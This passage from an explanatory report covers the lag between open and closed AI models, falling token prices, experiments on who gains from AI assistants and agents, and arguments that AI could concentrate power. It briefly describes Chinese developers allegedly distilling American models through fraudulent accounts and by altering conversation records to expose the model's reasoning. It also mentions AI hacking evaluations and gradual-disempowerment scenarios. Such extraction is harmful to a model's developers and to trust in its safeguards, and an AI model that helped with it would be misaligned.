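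The lag has no clear trend. Epoch AI's average rose from three months for January 2023 to October 2025 to four in early 2026. The lag seems to have shrunk on hacking tests, where the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) put it at 4 to 7 months for GLM-5.2, released in June, compared with 6 to 10 months for earlier open models. Raschka's release-day figures for major models go up and down: 71 days for Meta's Llama 3.1 in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 in early 2025, 95 for Kimi K3 in July 2026 and 64 for its successor.

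The lag can also be measured in ability. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), from the organization behind the Firefox browser, uses METR's data on how long a task a model can complete half the time, measured by how long the task takes a person. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind, and that the length of task closed models can handle doubles every 5.5 months. The lag formula from the first section then gives

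$$2^{4.4/5.5} \approx 1.74$$

so the best closed model can handle tasks about 74 percent longer than the best open one can. Mozilla also estimates that open models double faster, every 3.9 months. If both rates continued, open models would catch up, but a rate estimated from a few models can easily change.

### The falling price of a given score

GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT, scored about 65 percent on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* estimated that a model with that score cost $20 per million tokens in November 2022 and $0.07 in October 2024. The price fell by a factor of 286 in 23 months, or by about this much each year:

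$$\left(\frac{20}{0.07}\right)^{12/23} \approx 19$$

How fast prices fall depends heavily on the benchmark and the score. A 2025 study by Epoch AI found that prices fell by a factor of 9 to 900 per year. Even at the slowest rate, prices halve in less than four months, while the price of early printed books took about 29 years to halve.

More recent declines look slower. OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 at $1.25 per million input tokens, $0.125 for stored input and $10 for output. By CAISI's measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro offered about the same ability eight months later, at $1.74, $0.0145 and $3.48 for the same three. One step of the agent described earlier, which mostly rereads stored tokens, would have cost 2.9 cents with GPT-5 and 1.4 cents with V4 Pro. The price halved in eight months, which is equivalent to falling by a factor of about 3 a year.

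That is only one pair of models, and token prices are a rough guide to the cost of a finished task. When CAISI compared V4 Pro with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, V4 Pro cost between 53 percent less and 41 percent more to solve the same problems, depending on the benchmark.

Open models can be much cheaper than the top closed ones. 凤凰网's *Hugging Face最新报告* (2026), a Chinese news story about a report from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, describes a web-design test on which GLM-5.2 beat Claude Fable 5. GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 per million output tokens, compared with $50 for Fable 5. The saving is often smaller. Tunguz (2026), an investor, calculated in July that the median leading open model was about 15 percent cheaper than GPT-5.2 for a customer sending nine input tokens for each output token.

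### What it takes to run an open model

Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the performance of frontier models within a year or less. Memory limits which models a computer can run, because the computer has to hold all of a model's parameters. Developers can compress each parameter to half a byte with a small loss of accuracy. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B, which has 27 billion parameters, then needs about 14 gigabytes, and a good gaming computer has that much on its graphics card. Nemotron 3.5 Super has 120 billion parameters and needs about 60 gigabytes, so it requires an expensive laptop or a small specialized machine.

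The strongest open models are far too large to run on a household computer. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz, so it needs about 1,400 gigabytes of memory even when compressed. An Nvidia H200, one of the data-centre chips on which CAISI ran V4 Pro, has 141 gigabytes. Ten H200s would barely hold Kimi K3, with almost no memory left for users' text. A firm that rented 16 of them at $3 an hour each would pay $48 an hour, or about $420,000 a year, whether or not anyone used the model. For the same money it could buy roughly 95 billion output tokens at GLM-5.2's price.

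Most small firms therefore rent open models by the token, much as they rent closed ones. But any company with enough chips can offer the same open model, so hosts have to compete on price. Brand and Lambert report an estimate that DeepSeek kept up to 90 percent of its token revenue after paying to run the model. In October DeepSeek published the software that made this margin possible. Brand and Lambert expect other hosts to adopt it, which should lower prices or raise the hosts' profits.

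### The "Meek Models" argument

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that the gap between rich and poor developers should eventually shrink even if the rich ones keep spending exponentially more. Their argument starts from loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token of its training text. Researchers have found that loss $L$ falls predictably as the compute $C$ used in training rises:

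$$L = A\,C^{-\alpha} + L_0$$

Here $L_0$ is a floor that no model can get below, because human writing is partly unpredictable. The paper uses estimates of 1,070 for $A$ and 0.155 for $\alpha$. Because $\alpha$ is so small, ten times the compute removes only about 30 percent of the loss above the floor.

Suppose a small developer always spends $1,000 on training. Chips improve by a factor of 1.4 a year and training methods by a factor of 2.8, so the same money buys about 3.9 times as much effective compute each year. A leading developer starts from the same budget, gets the same improvements, and also multiplies its spending by about 3.6 every year. Its effective compute therefore grows by a factor of 14 a year. After $t$ years, the gap in loss between the two is

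$$\Delta L = A\,C_0^{-\alpha}\left(3.9^{-\alpha t} - 14^{-\alpha t}\right)$$

where $C_0$ is what $1,000 bought at the start. The gap opens to about 0.20 after a little over three years, then closes. After ten years it is about 0.09, although the leader is by then spending more than 300,000 times as much. After twenty years it is about 0.01. The leader is pressing against the floor, and the small developer is slowly getting there too.

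People who only run models catch up sooner. If prices fall ninefold a year, a fixed budget per token pays for a model about nine times as large each year, until the user can afford the best one. The paper checked this against benchmark scores and found that models costing between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens had rapidly closed in on the best ones. But when Gundlach and colleagues compared models by size instead of price, the gap seemed constant or growing.

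The result is sensitive to $\alpha$. With an older estimate of 0.057, the gap would be widest about ten years after the start rather than three. The model also assumes that everyone gets better training methods at the same time. In practice, leading companies keep many of their methods secret, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's report.

A more serious problem is that the floor exists only because the model learns to predict a fixed body of human text. Companies increasingly train models by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and the training strengthens whatever worked. A model trained this way can go beyond imitating people, so it is unclear whether a floor exists. Gundlach and colleagues are uncertain whether their theoretical model holds in this case. But small developers can use reinforcement learning too. Xiaomi built MiMo-V2.6-Pro on the same base as its predecessor,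 spent far more on reinforcement learning, and published a detailed account of its method.

Small differences in loss can also matter a lot in long tasks. A model that gets each step right 99 percent of the time and one that does so 95 percent of the time look almost equal on single questions. But on a task with fifty steps that must all go right, the first succeeds 61 percent of the time and the second 8 percent.

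CAISI's results fit this pattern. V4 Pro scored 90 percent on a test of graduate-level science questions, compared with 96 percent for GPT-5.5. On a test that required rewriting whole programs in another language, V4 Pro scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78 percent. Across all the tests, CAISI's estimates imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given problem were about 14 times as high. If V4 Pro had a one-in-five chance of solving a problem, GPT-5.5 would have a nearly four-in-five chance. The models have mostly converged on exam questions, as the paper predicted, but not on long practical tasks.

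### Good enough, or better than the other side

Falling prices for last year's abilities don't help a buyer who needs this year's, which Leicht expects to keep getting more expensive. The evidence from list prices is mixed. The agent's step cost 2.9 cents with GPT-5, OpenAI's flagship in August 2025, and 13 cents with GPT-6.2 Astra. But over roughly the same period, the price of Anthropic's top public model fell by almost half, from $15 to $8 per million input tokens and from $75 to $40 per million output tokens.

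Whether falling prices are enough depends on what people use AI for. For some uses, a model only has to be good enough, even if other people have better ones. Mozilla describes farmers in East Africa who photograph a cassava leaf and get a diagnosis from a small model that runs on the phone without a signal. If the diagnosis is right, the farmer loses nothing when a plantation company has a better model. Translation, tutoring and routine paperwork are similar. An open model that is six months old may do everything the user needs for these tasks, in which case tiered access stops being important.

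In a contest, what matters is being better than the other side. Economists often describe contests with a formula in which the stronger side wins with probability

$$P = \frac{a^r}{a^r + b^r}$$

where $a$ and $b$ are the two sides' strengths and $r$ measures how decisive strength is. Suppose one side's AI is 1.74 times as strong as the other's, to borrow the figure for the open lag. If $r$ is 1, the stronger side wins 64 percent of the time. If $r$ is 5, it wins 94 percent of the time. The lag is the same in both cases, and so is its length in months.

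Trading is probably close to the second case. If two funds trade on the same news, the one that interprets it first takes most of the gain. In a lawsuit, a stronger model may matter less, because there are only so many documents to read and precedents to find. Once both sides' models have found them all, a better model adds little unless it also argues better. Gundlach and colleagues similarly argue that in games, a player with ever more compute may keep pulling ahead, but the advantage can shrink as both sides approach perfect play.

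The gap between open and closed models is best measured in cybersecurity. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compared Kimi K3 with the strongest closed models. On 41 recent flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Chrome, the strongest closed models took full control of the program in 20 cases on average, and Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models.

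But an attacker with a weaker model can still succeed if the defender is slow. Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3 built working attacks, at a cost of about $1,000 each, from security fixes that Firefox's developers had published but not yet sent to users. A defender with a stronger model would be no safer until it had installed the fix. The House Committee on Homeland Security (2026), in a joint report with the House's committee on the Chinese Communist Party, says that an attacker who broke into several South Korean banks in the autumn used a DeepSeek model. Open release therefore narrows the gap between large and small organizations, but it also gives criminals better tools for attacks.

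### What could end the catch-up

Part of the catch-up may depend on distillation. The House committees allege that major Chinese developers collected the outputs of American models on a large scale, using fraudulent accounts and proxy networks, which disguise where a request comes from. According to *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (Zhou, 2026), Anthropic made this harder in October by stopping users from altering the record of a conversation, a way of getting the model to reveal its reasoning. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of the progress came from distillation, so it is hard to say how much further behind open models would fall without it.

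American controls on chip exports are another limit. Krywko (2026), in *China's open AI strategy is changing the race*, reports that Moonshot stopped accepting new subscribers three days after launching Kimi K3 because it had run out of computing capacity. Publishing the weights got around the shortage by letting companies elsewhere run the model on their own chips, but it doesn't help with training the next model. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warned in November that chip controls and the crackdown on distillation could stretch the Chinese lag to as much as nine months.

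The US government could also restrict the use of Chinese models. In August the White House was considering a ban, despite protests from Nvidia and other technology companies (Hess, 2026, *US still pinning down AI approach*). Mozilla reported in September that Washington had decided against a ban. The Department of Homeland Security has since barred DeepSeek and its models from federal civilian contracts. In November the administration was weighing a rule that would make companies disclose their use of Chinese models, which might deter some of them (AsiaOne, 2026, *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*).

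China could cut off the supply of its open models. On 16 October it proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, as reported in AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). The rules would cover models that companies deploy abroad, but not access through an API. If China applied them strictly, foreigners could use Chinese models only on servers that a Chinese company controlled and could switch off. The proposal has had little effect so far. Brand and Lambert say that open releases would get automatic approval, and DeepSeek and MiniMax, another Chinese developer, completed registration within a week, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

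Developers may also decide for themselves to stop releasing models openly. The House committees say that Chinese developers are running heavy losses with state support, and that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Safety is another reason to hold back. In August Z.ai delayed publishing GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks because the model was so good at hacking, Axios reported. A developer more worried about its next model could wait much longer or never publish it.

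If the Chinese releases ended, Kimi K3.1 Pro would stay available, but any stronger open model would have to come from somewhere else. The best American open model, Ergo, was about six months behind the closed frontier on 3 December by Raschka's measure, compared with about three for Kimi K3.1 Pro. If American companies stopped too, models already downloaded would keep working but would never improve. If a firm were still using Kimi K3.1 Pro in December 2027, the best closed model could by then handle tasks more than six times as long as Kimi K3.1 Pro could, at Mozilla's estimate of a 5.5-month doubling time.

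## Experiments on who gains from AI

A better AI model gives its user an advantage only if it changes what they achieve. Economists have tested AI's effect by giving it to some people, withholding it from others and comparing the results. Most early experiments found that AI helped weaker workers more than stronger ones.

### Beginners who caught up

The best-known study, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2023), followed 5,172 customer-support workers whose employer introduced, in stages, an AI assistant that suggested replies to customers. The researchers compared workers who had the assistant with colleagues still waiting for it, and found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 percent on average. In an early draft, they reported a 34 percent gain for novices and low-skilled workers. The best and most experienced workers got slightly faster, but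 the quality of their work fell slightly.

The likely reason is that the assistant had picked up methods that the firm's best workers had learned through long experience, and made them available to everyone else, including new employees. The best workers gained little because they already knew these methods.

An experiment soon after ChatGPT appeared found a similar pattern in office writing. Noy and Zhang, in *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, gave 453 college-educated professionals writing tasks typical of their jobs and let half of them use ChatGPT. The ChatGPT group took 40 percent less time and the quality of their work was 18 percent higher, with the weaker writers gaining most.

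*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* reports an experiment with 758 consultants at the Boston Consulting Group. On tasks that suited the AI, it raised the scores of below-average consultants by 43 percent and those of above-average consultants by 17 percent. At those rates, a below-average consultant who would score 40 without AI would score about 57 with it, and an above-average one who would score 60 would score about 70, narrowing the gap from 20 points to 13.

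These studies compared people whom an employer had already selected for the same kind of job. Society's larger gaps are between people with different amounts of education. To study those gaps, Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, recruited 1,174 Argentine adults aged 25 to 45 with a wide range of schooling. Each participant got an email from a fictional boss about a business problem, studied several sources of information, and wrote a reply diagnosing the problem and proposing a solution. A randomly chosen group could use an assistant running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. Good answers earned up to about $18 in gift cards.

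Without AI, participants who had completed more than half of a post-secondary degree scored 0.548 standard deviations higher than those with less education. If scores followed a bell curve, the average member of the better-educated group outscored about 71 percent of the less educated group. AI raised the less educated group's scores by 1.242 standard deviations and the better-educated group's by 0.834, so the gap shrank to about 0.14, a quarter of its original size.

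Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without AI. Less educated participants who had used AI did slightly better than those who had not, so they had learned something from it. But they scored 0.2 standard deviations below better-educated participants who had also used AI. People who had used the assistant heavily and also worked hard on the task themselves did much better on these questions. The whole exercise took about 21 minutes and required no special knowledge, so it is weak evidence about jobs that take years to learn.

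### The Kenyan entrepreneurs

*The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance* (Otis, Clarke and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of AI business advice among 640 owners of small Kenyan businesses, such as poultry farms, fast-food shops and internet cafés. The economists began recruiting the owners in 2023. They gave a randomly chosen part of the group free use of a GPT-4 assistant over WhatsApp, and gave the rest a standard business guide, which almost nobody used. They then surveyed all the owners about their revenues and profits four times over two months.

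On average, the AI assistant had no measurable effect. But owners whose businesses were doing better than the median before the trial improved by about 15 percent, while the rest did about 8 percent worse than similar owners without AI. In the later journal version, Otis and colleagues put the loss at nearly 10 percent and said the stronger owners "may have benefited" by over 15 percent. If those figures applied to profits, a strong business that had earned four times as much as a weak one would now earn about five times as much.

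Weak and strong performers asked similar questions and got similar advice. The assistant offered three to five suggestions per question, so the average owner received nearly two dozen during the trial. Weak performers tended to choose generic ones, such as cutting prices or advertising more, which can easily cost a small shop more than they bring in. Strong performers found changes that suited their business, such as a new source of power during blackouts or a car-wash detergent that customers wanted.

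The owners reported their own figures, and two months is a short time to judge a business. The owners were also not typical of Kenya's poor, since the median participant was 26 and had a college degree. Still, this trial measured changes in people's incomes rather than their performance on a set task, and it found a widening gap.

### Why the results differ

An AI assistant can give support workers good answers to common problems because the firm's best workers have solved them many times, but a shop owner's assistant can't predict which of its ideas will work on a particular street in Nairobi, so the owner has to decide.

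For example, suppose three business owners use the same AI assistant, and it gives them the same 20 suggestions. Five would each raise profits by 6 percent, and the other 15 would each lower them by 2 percent. An owner who picks one at random gains nothing on average, because $0.25 \times 6 - 0.75 \times 2 = 0$. An owner who knows the business well enough to rule out ten of the bad ones, and picks at random from the rest, gains an average of 2 percent. An owner who distrusts the unusual suggestions, and therefore rejects the five good ones, loses 2 percent.

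Judgment matters even in well-defined work when the AI is unreliable. The researchers also gave the Boston consultants a task that looked about as hard as the others but was chosen because the AI was bad at it. Consultants with AI were 19 percentage points less likely to get it right than those without.

*Generative AI and the Productivity Divide* (2026) describes an experiment in which participants taught themselves a technical subject with either an AI model or traditional materials. Skill at getting useful answers out of the model and checking them predicted who gained from AI, while grades and prior knowledge did not. Some people who lacked this skill did worse with AI. Giving participants maps of the concepts they were studying reduced the spread of results. If the skill is this separate from academic success, and training can replace some of it, AI could let some newcomers overtake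 people with better credentials.

It is less clear who gains from AI in programming. Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users* summarizes a study of more than 30 million contributions by about 160,000 programmers. Less experienced programmers used AI most, but experienced ones got the productivity gains. The data end in 2024, before most programmers used agents.

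### Directing an agent

An agent does more of the work than an assistant that suggests replies, so its user spends more time deciding what to ask for and checking the result. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), the largest study of this, analyzed about 400,000 sessions with its programming agent, Claude Code, between October 2025 and April 2026. People made most of the decisions about what to do, while Claude made most of those about how to do it.

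Claude did more work per instruction for users who understood the problem better. According to *Who the Agent Rewards* (2026), a guide to this research, 15 percent of sessions by users Anthropic rated as novices at the task ended in verified success, compared with 28 to 33 percent of other sessions. When sessions ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code in about 19 percent of them, versus 5 to 7 percent for everyone else.

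A novice here means someone who doesn't understand the particular problem, whatever their job. People in most occupations completed coding tasks almost as often as professional programmers did. An accountant who knows how a set of books should balance can direct Claude well without knowing how to program. Agents may therefore make programming skill less valuable while favoring people who know the business that the program serves.

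Anthropic's figures are observational, and the company judged each user's expertise from the session itself, so a user whose session was going badly for other reasons might have looked like a novice. The analysis also left out agents that run without a person in the conversation.

*(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), a smaller experiment, found that novices with a coding agent submitted code as accurate as experts' but understood it less well. Participants with agents started with better code than those without, but did no better when they had to extend it, apparently because they understood it less well. The released data cover only 54 websites that participants built.

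Whether workers share in the gains from an AI agent also depends on how their employer pays them. *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (2026) describes a trial that the Chinese online retailer Alibaba ran with 647 customer-service workers in August 2024. For 17 days, 302 workers supervised an agent that handled some of their chats, while the other 345 handled every chat themselves. For chats the agent could take, Alibaba paid workers the same rate whether they or the agent handled them, so a worker who could supervise several at once could earn more. An employer could instead cut the rate, and in Norway's broadband expansion employers kept most of the gain.

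### Bargaining between unequal agents

In all these studies, a person either had AI or didn't, and nobody's AI worked against anyone else's. *The Automated but Risky Game* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when buyer and seller both use AI agents and one agent is weaker. The researchers collected the retail prices of 100 real products, including electronics, vehicles and houses, and estimated what each had cost the seller. A buyer agent with a budget then haggled for up to 30 rounds with a seller agent that knew the cost. They tested nine models in both roles, on a sample of 50 products and with five budgets.

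Zhu and colleagues measured the disadvantage of having a weaker agent, using DeepSeek-R1 as the strong model and three older or smaller models as the weak ones. They compared results on 39 negotiations that every pairing completed.

| Buyer's model | Seller's model | Average discount from retail price | Average price, compared with two strong agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-R1 | 6.1% | – |
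| GPT-3.5 | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.0% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | DeepSeek-R1 | 3.1% | 2.1% higher |
| Qwen2.5-14B | DeepSeek-R1 | 5.1% | 1.1% higher |
| DeepSeek-R1 | GPT-3.5 | 17.4% | 14.1% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1% | 7.6% lower |
| DeepSeek-R1 | Qwen2.5-14B | 11.3% | 6.9% lower |

Buyers with weak agents paid up to 2 percent more, or about $600 on a $30,000 car. Sellers with weak agents lost an average of 9.5 percent of the price, and would lose a larger share of their profit. If an item costs the seller $80 and would normally sell for $100, a price cut of 14.1 percent removes about 70 percent of the profit.

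Weak agents also broke their instructions more often. Qwen2.5-7B exceeded the buyer's budget in 11.8 percent of cases, compared with 1.7 percent for DeepSeek-R1. Some buyer agents revealed their budget early, and the seller then asked for that amount, even when it was above the retail price. Buyers with large budgets therefore tended to get worse deals than buyers with small ones.

Houses weigh heavily in the table's averages, because the typical payment was over $1.4 million. The sales were also imaginary, and the models are now old. But a follow-up with newer models, *The Illusion of Rationality* (2025), found that stronger models still exploited weaker ones. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) found that AI agents bargaining in simulated supply chains reached agreement 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the total gain available. When so little of the gain is lost, the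 two sides compete mostly over how to divide it.

Anthropic tested unequal agents by having them trade real goods for its employees. In December 2025, 69 employees in its San Francisco office told Claude what they wanted to sell and buy, and each got a budget of $100. Their agents then advertised, haggled and agreed sales on the company's messaging system without consulting them. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) reports 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total.

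Anthropic ran the market four times in parallel and honoured the deals from only one run. In two of the runs, each participant had a 50 percent chance of having Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model, as their agent instead of Claude Opus 4.5, then its best. For the same item, sellers with Opus got $2.68 more on average than sellers with Haiku, and buyers with Opus paid $2.45 less than buyers with Haiku. These gaps were 12 to 13 percent of the average price of about $20. One employee's broken folding bicycle sold to the same buyer for $65 when Opus was the seller's agent and $38 when Haiku was. Participants with Opus also completed about two more deals each than those with Haiku.

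The people with weaker agents did not notice their disadvantage. On a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 meant fair to both sides, participants rated Opus's deals 4.05 on average and Haiku's 4.06. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed run and Opus in the other, 17 preferred the results of their Opus run and 11 those of their Haiku run, a split that could easily be due to chance. Each person saw the price their agent had agreed to, but not the price a better agent would have got.

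Asking the agent to bargain aggressively did not reliably change prices, so participants could not make up for a weak model with tougher instructions. Anthropic's free plan includes Haiku but not Opus, so the experiment's comparison roughly matches one between free and paying users. But the trial was small and involved employees of a single AI company. Anthropic also notes that Opus may have found better opportunities to trade, in which case the price differences would overstate its skill at bargaining.

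### The agentic inequality argument

Sharp and colleagues use the term "agentic inequality" for differences in power and outcomes caused by unequal access to AI agents. They argue that agents differ from earlier technologies in two ways. Someone with enough money can delegate work to many agents at once. Agents also compete directly with each other, so a contest that used to depend on people's choices may depend on whose agents are better. The researchers doubt that beginners will keep the gains seen in early experiments, because people did the work in those experiments and agents may come to do nearly all of it.

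The bargaining experiments support the claim about competition. In both, the side with the weaker model lost money, and in Anthropic's it could not tell that it had. There is much less evidence on delegation, because none of these experiments gave one side more agents than the other. The doubt about beginners is consistent with Anthropic's coding data, in which users who understood the problem did best. But novices with agents in *(Im)Paired Programming* matched experts on the initial task, so agents can close some gaps.

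An objection is that rich people have always been able to hire lawyers, brokers and accountants to act for them, while most other people have not. AI makes a delegate cheap enough for almost everyone, so it could narrow this gap. Sharp and colleagues accept that societies tolerate large differences in access to expert help, and that ordinary people's agents could compare prices, spot deceptive offers and negotiate for them.

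Zhu and colleagues' results partly support the objection. Even the weakest buyer agent got 3 percent off the retail price against a strong seller, so someone who would otherwise have paid full price is better off with a weak agent than with none. But retailers could respond by raising list prices. Fixed prices also protect poor bargainers, since everyone pays the same, and that protection would disappear if shops expected every customer to send an agent.

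The objection is weaker when the number of delegates matters. Suppose a human assistant costs $800 a day and an agent costs $130, as in the earlier example of a day's heavy use. A household with $200 to spend could not afford a human assistant but can now afford one agent. A firm with $100,000 could have hired 125 people and can now run about 770 agents. For filling in a tax return, the household's first agent matters far more than the firm's extra 645. If the two oppose each other in a lawsuit or an auction, the extra agents might decide it. The firm also no longer has to recruit and manage hundreds of people, which used to limit how many delegates money could buy.

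Cheap AI agents also don't give people the judgment to use them well. The Kenyan entrepreneurs who got the assistant could use it free and without limit, but those whose businesses were already struggling did worse with it. A wealthy family's good lawyer will refuse a foolish instruction and owes the family a professional duty, whereas a cheap agent may carry out a bad plan efficiently.

### From more code to more software

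The value of a thousand agents depends on whether anyone can use what they produce. The best evidence comes from software, where agents are most advanced. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, when AI tools were less widespread, and compared what the two did next.

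Autocomplete tools raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40 percent. Adding agents that work alongside the developer brought the total increase to 140 percent, and adding agents that work unsupervised brought it to 180 percent. Developers who had been less active beforehand gained more. But the full set of tools raised the number of projects developers worked on by only 50 percent and the number of software releases by only 30 percent.

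Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still do, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a product is ready. They model each stage of production as a combination of what arrives from the stage before, $X$, and human effort, $H$. With equal weights, the output is

$$Y = \left(\tfrac{1}{2}X^{\rho} + \tfrac{1}{2}H^{\rho}\right)^{1/\rho}, \qquad \rho = \frac{\sigma - 1}{\sigma}$$

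Here $\sigma$ measures how easily one input can replace the other. They estimate it at 0.25, so the two are poor substitutes and $\rho$ is $-3$. If $X$ and $H$ both start at 1, output is also 1. If AI then raises $X$ to 2.8, the increase they found in commits, and human effort stays the same, output rises to only 1.24. However large $X$ became, output would never exceed 1.26. The equal weights are an illustration, but any positive weights would produce a ceiling.

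Even finished software may go unused. Demirer and colleagues tracked new apps in four large marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps has grown since mid-2025, but total use of new apps in their first three months has not. A rising share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience. Either the extra apps were poor, or customers had not yet discovered them.

The study relied mainly on public code, so it missed most of the software that companies write for themselves. Bias in who chose to adopt AI may also have affected the results, though adopters and their matches had been on similar paths beforehand. Results from a single generation of tools can also become outdated quickly. In a 2025 randomized trial cited in the study, experienced programmers were 19 percent less productive with agents.

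The bottleneck makes it harder to succeed just by buying more tokens. A rich newcomer could run a thousand coding agents and still lack people to check their work and customers to use it. An established software company already has both, so cheap code may be worth more to it than to a newcomer. This advantage would shrink if future models could review code as well as they write it, but the company would still have its customers.

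## How unequal access could turn into concentrated power

A firm with better AI agents may write more software and negotiate better deals, but it still needs employees who come to work, customers with money and a government that protects its property. Any of them can refuse to cooperate, which limits what the firm's owners can do with their wealth. Some researchers argue that advanced AI would remove this limit, so that whoever controlled the best systems could hold power indefinitely. Their arguments concern labour, wealth and force.

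### Labour: when the powerful no longer need people

Drago and Laine (2025), in *The Intelligence Curse*, and Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, make similar arguments from three premises:

1. Rulers and owners look after ordinary people largely because they need them to work, pay taxes and fight.
2. AI and robots will be able to do nearly all of this better and more cheaply.
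3. Companies and states that keep relying on people will lose out to those that don't.

They conclude that the powerful will have little reason to look after ordinary people, who will have little means of making them.

Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two ways people influence the economy and the state. They vote, strike and choose what to buy, and they also have influence because both depend on them. For example, police officers can refuse an order, and officials can apply a harsh law gently. In the United States, about 60 percent of national income pays for labour, and consumer spending is about 70 percent of the economy. If companies paid for machines instead of workers, households would lose their wages and much of their influence as customers.

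Drago and Laine's main evidence comes from countries that depend on oil. A government with enough oil revenue doesn't need its people to be productive, so it gains little by educating them. Economists call the poor results the resource curse. But oil states differ greatly. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman and Equatorial Guinea, which both had resource income of slightly over $8,000 per person between 1995 and 2014. The same autocrats had ruled them since the 1970s. In Oman, child mortality fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant mortality was still 109 per thousand in 2010. Eibl and Hertog think rulers' policies depend on what they see as threats to their survival. If they are right, an autocrat who needed no workers might still share the income from AI because he feared a revolt.

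Norway avoided the resource curse because it had a stable democracy and a competent civil service before it found oil. Its oil fund is now worth more than $300,000 per citizen. Drago and Laine cite Masi and Ricciuti, who found that most countries became less democratic after discovering oil, but that those already fairly democratic did not. This is encouraging for rich democracies, but AI might replace soldiers, judges and tax officials, which oil never did.

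The second premise is the least certain. Drago and Laine accept that regulation, unions and high costs could slow automation, and that some senior jobs depend on trust and prestige. Demirer and colleagues found that even in software, the work people still do has limited the gains from automation. Partial automation can also give the remaining workers more bargaining power. A hundred technicians who keep an automated port running could close it with a strike, much as the Lancashire strikers of 1842 stopped whole mills. But that would not help the thousands of dockers the port no longer employed.

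Voters also have power that does not come from their work. Retired people do little paid work and do not serve in armies, yet democracies spend heavily on their pensions. Kulveit and colleagues reply that elections could continue but matter less, because politicians would rely on AI for advice and for drafting and interpreting laws. Fear of unrest also helped British workers win the vote, but a government that could predict and stop protests would have less to fear from ignoring voters. No country has yet automated its government or police to this extent, so this part of the argument is a forecast.

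Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that Kulveit and colleagues describe a society sliding into catastrophe without serious opposition. He says their feedback loops only make things worse, whereas real people notice what is happening, organize and fight back. The expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before the technology arrives, just as customers who expect a bank to fail can cause its failure by withdrawing their money. His historical analogies make a smooth decline look unlikely, but they don't show that resistance would succeed. Handloom weavers protested for years and still lost their trade. Protest is also more likely to work while employers and armies still need people.

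Kulveit and colleagues think that people at the top would also risk losing power. Managers who insisted on checking every decision would be slower than competitors who let AI decide, so they would be under pressure to hand over control. Owners might remain very rich while AI made almost all the decisions, which would be an odd kind of entrenchment.

### Wealth: when fortunes stop changing hands

Trammell and Patel, in *Capital in the 22nd Century*, an essay from December 2025, start from the work of the French economist Thomas Piketty. Piketty argued in 2013 that inequality tends to grow from generation to generation, because the rich save more than the poor and earn higher returns. Trammell, an economist, and Patel, the podcaster who wants companies to release their internal models, think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right about the future. Their argument has four premises:

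1. AI and robots will replace labour so fully that almost all income goes to the owners of capital.
2. The richest owners will save more than others and earn higher returns.
3. People without capital will no longer be able to make new fortunes through talent.
4. No war, tax or spendthrift heir will break up the old fortunes.

The conclusion is that nearly everything will eventually belong to the people who are richest when automation is complete, or to their heirs.

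The first premise is the most important. In the past, capital has needed workers. A third hammer is of little use to someone with two hands, so as the rich accumulated machines, each extra machine earned less and wages rose. Allen's explanation of how Engels' pause ended relies on the same mechanism. Whether this continues depends on $\sigma$, the measure of substitution that Demirer and colleagues estimated for software, applied here to capital and labour. In the standard model, the ratio of capital's income to labour's income is

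$$R = c\left(\frac{K}{L}\right)^{(\sigma-1)/\sigma}$$

where $K$ is the amount of capital, $L$ the amount of labour and $c$ a constant. Suppose that capital starts with 30 percent of all income and that capital per worker then rises tenfold. If $\sigma$ is 0.5, capital's share falls to 4 percent. If $\sigma$ is 2, it rises to 58 percent, and after a hundredfold increase it would be 81 percent.

In practice, capital's share in rich countries has stayed between 20 and 40 percent, partly because most inventions have saved labour and so offset the growth in capital. Trammell and Patel cite a review of 2,419 estimates that found capital is not a close substitute for labour in the United States. Demirer and colleagues' low estimate for software also supports this. The evidence so far is against the first premise, but Trammell and Patel expect AI and robots to eventually be good enough to push $\sigma$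 above 1.

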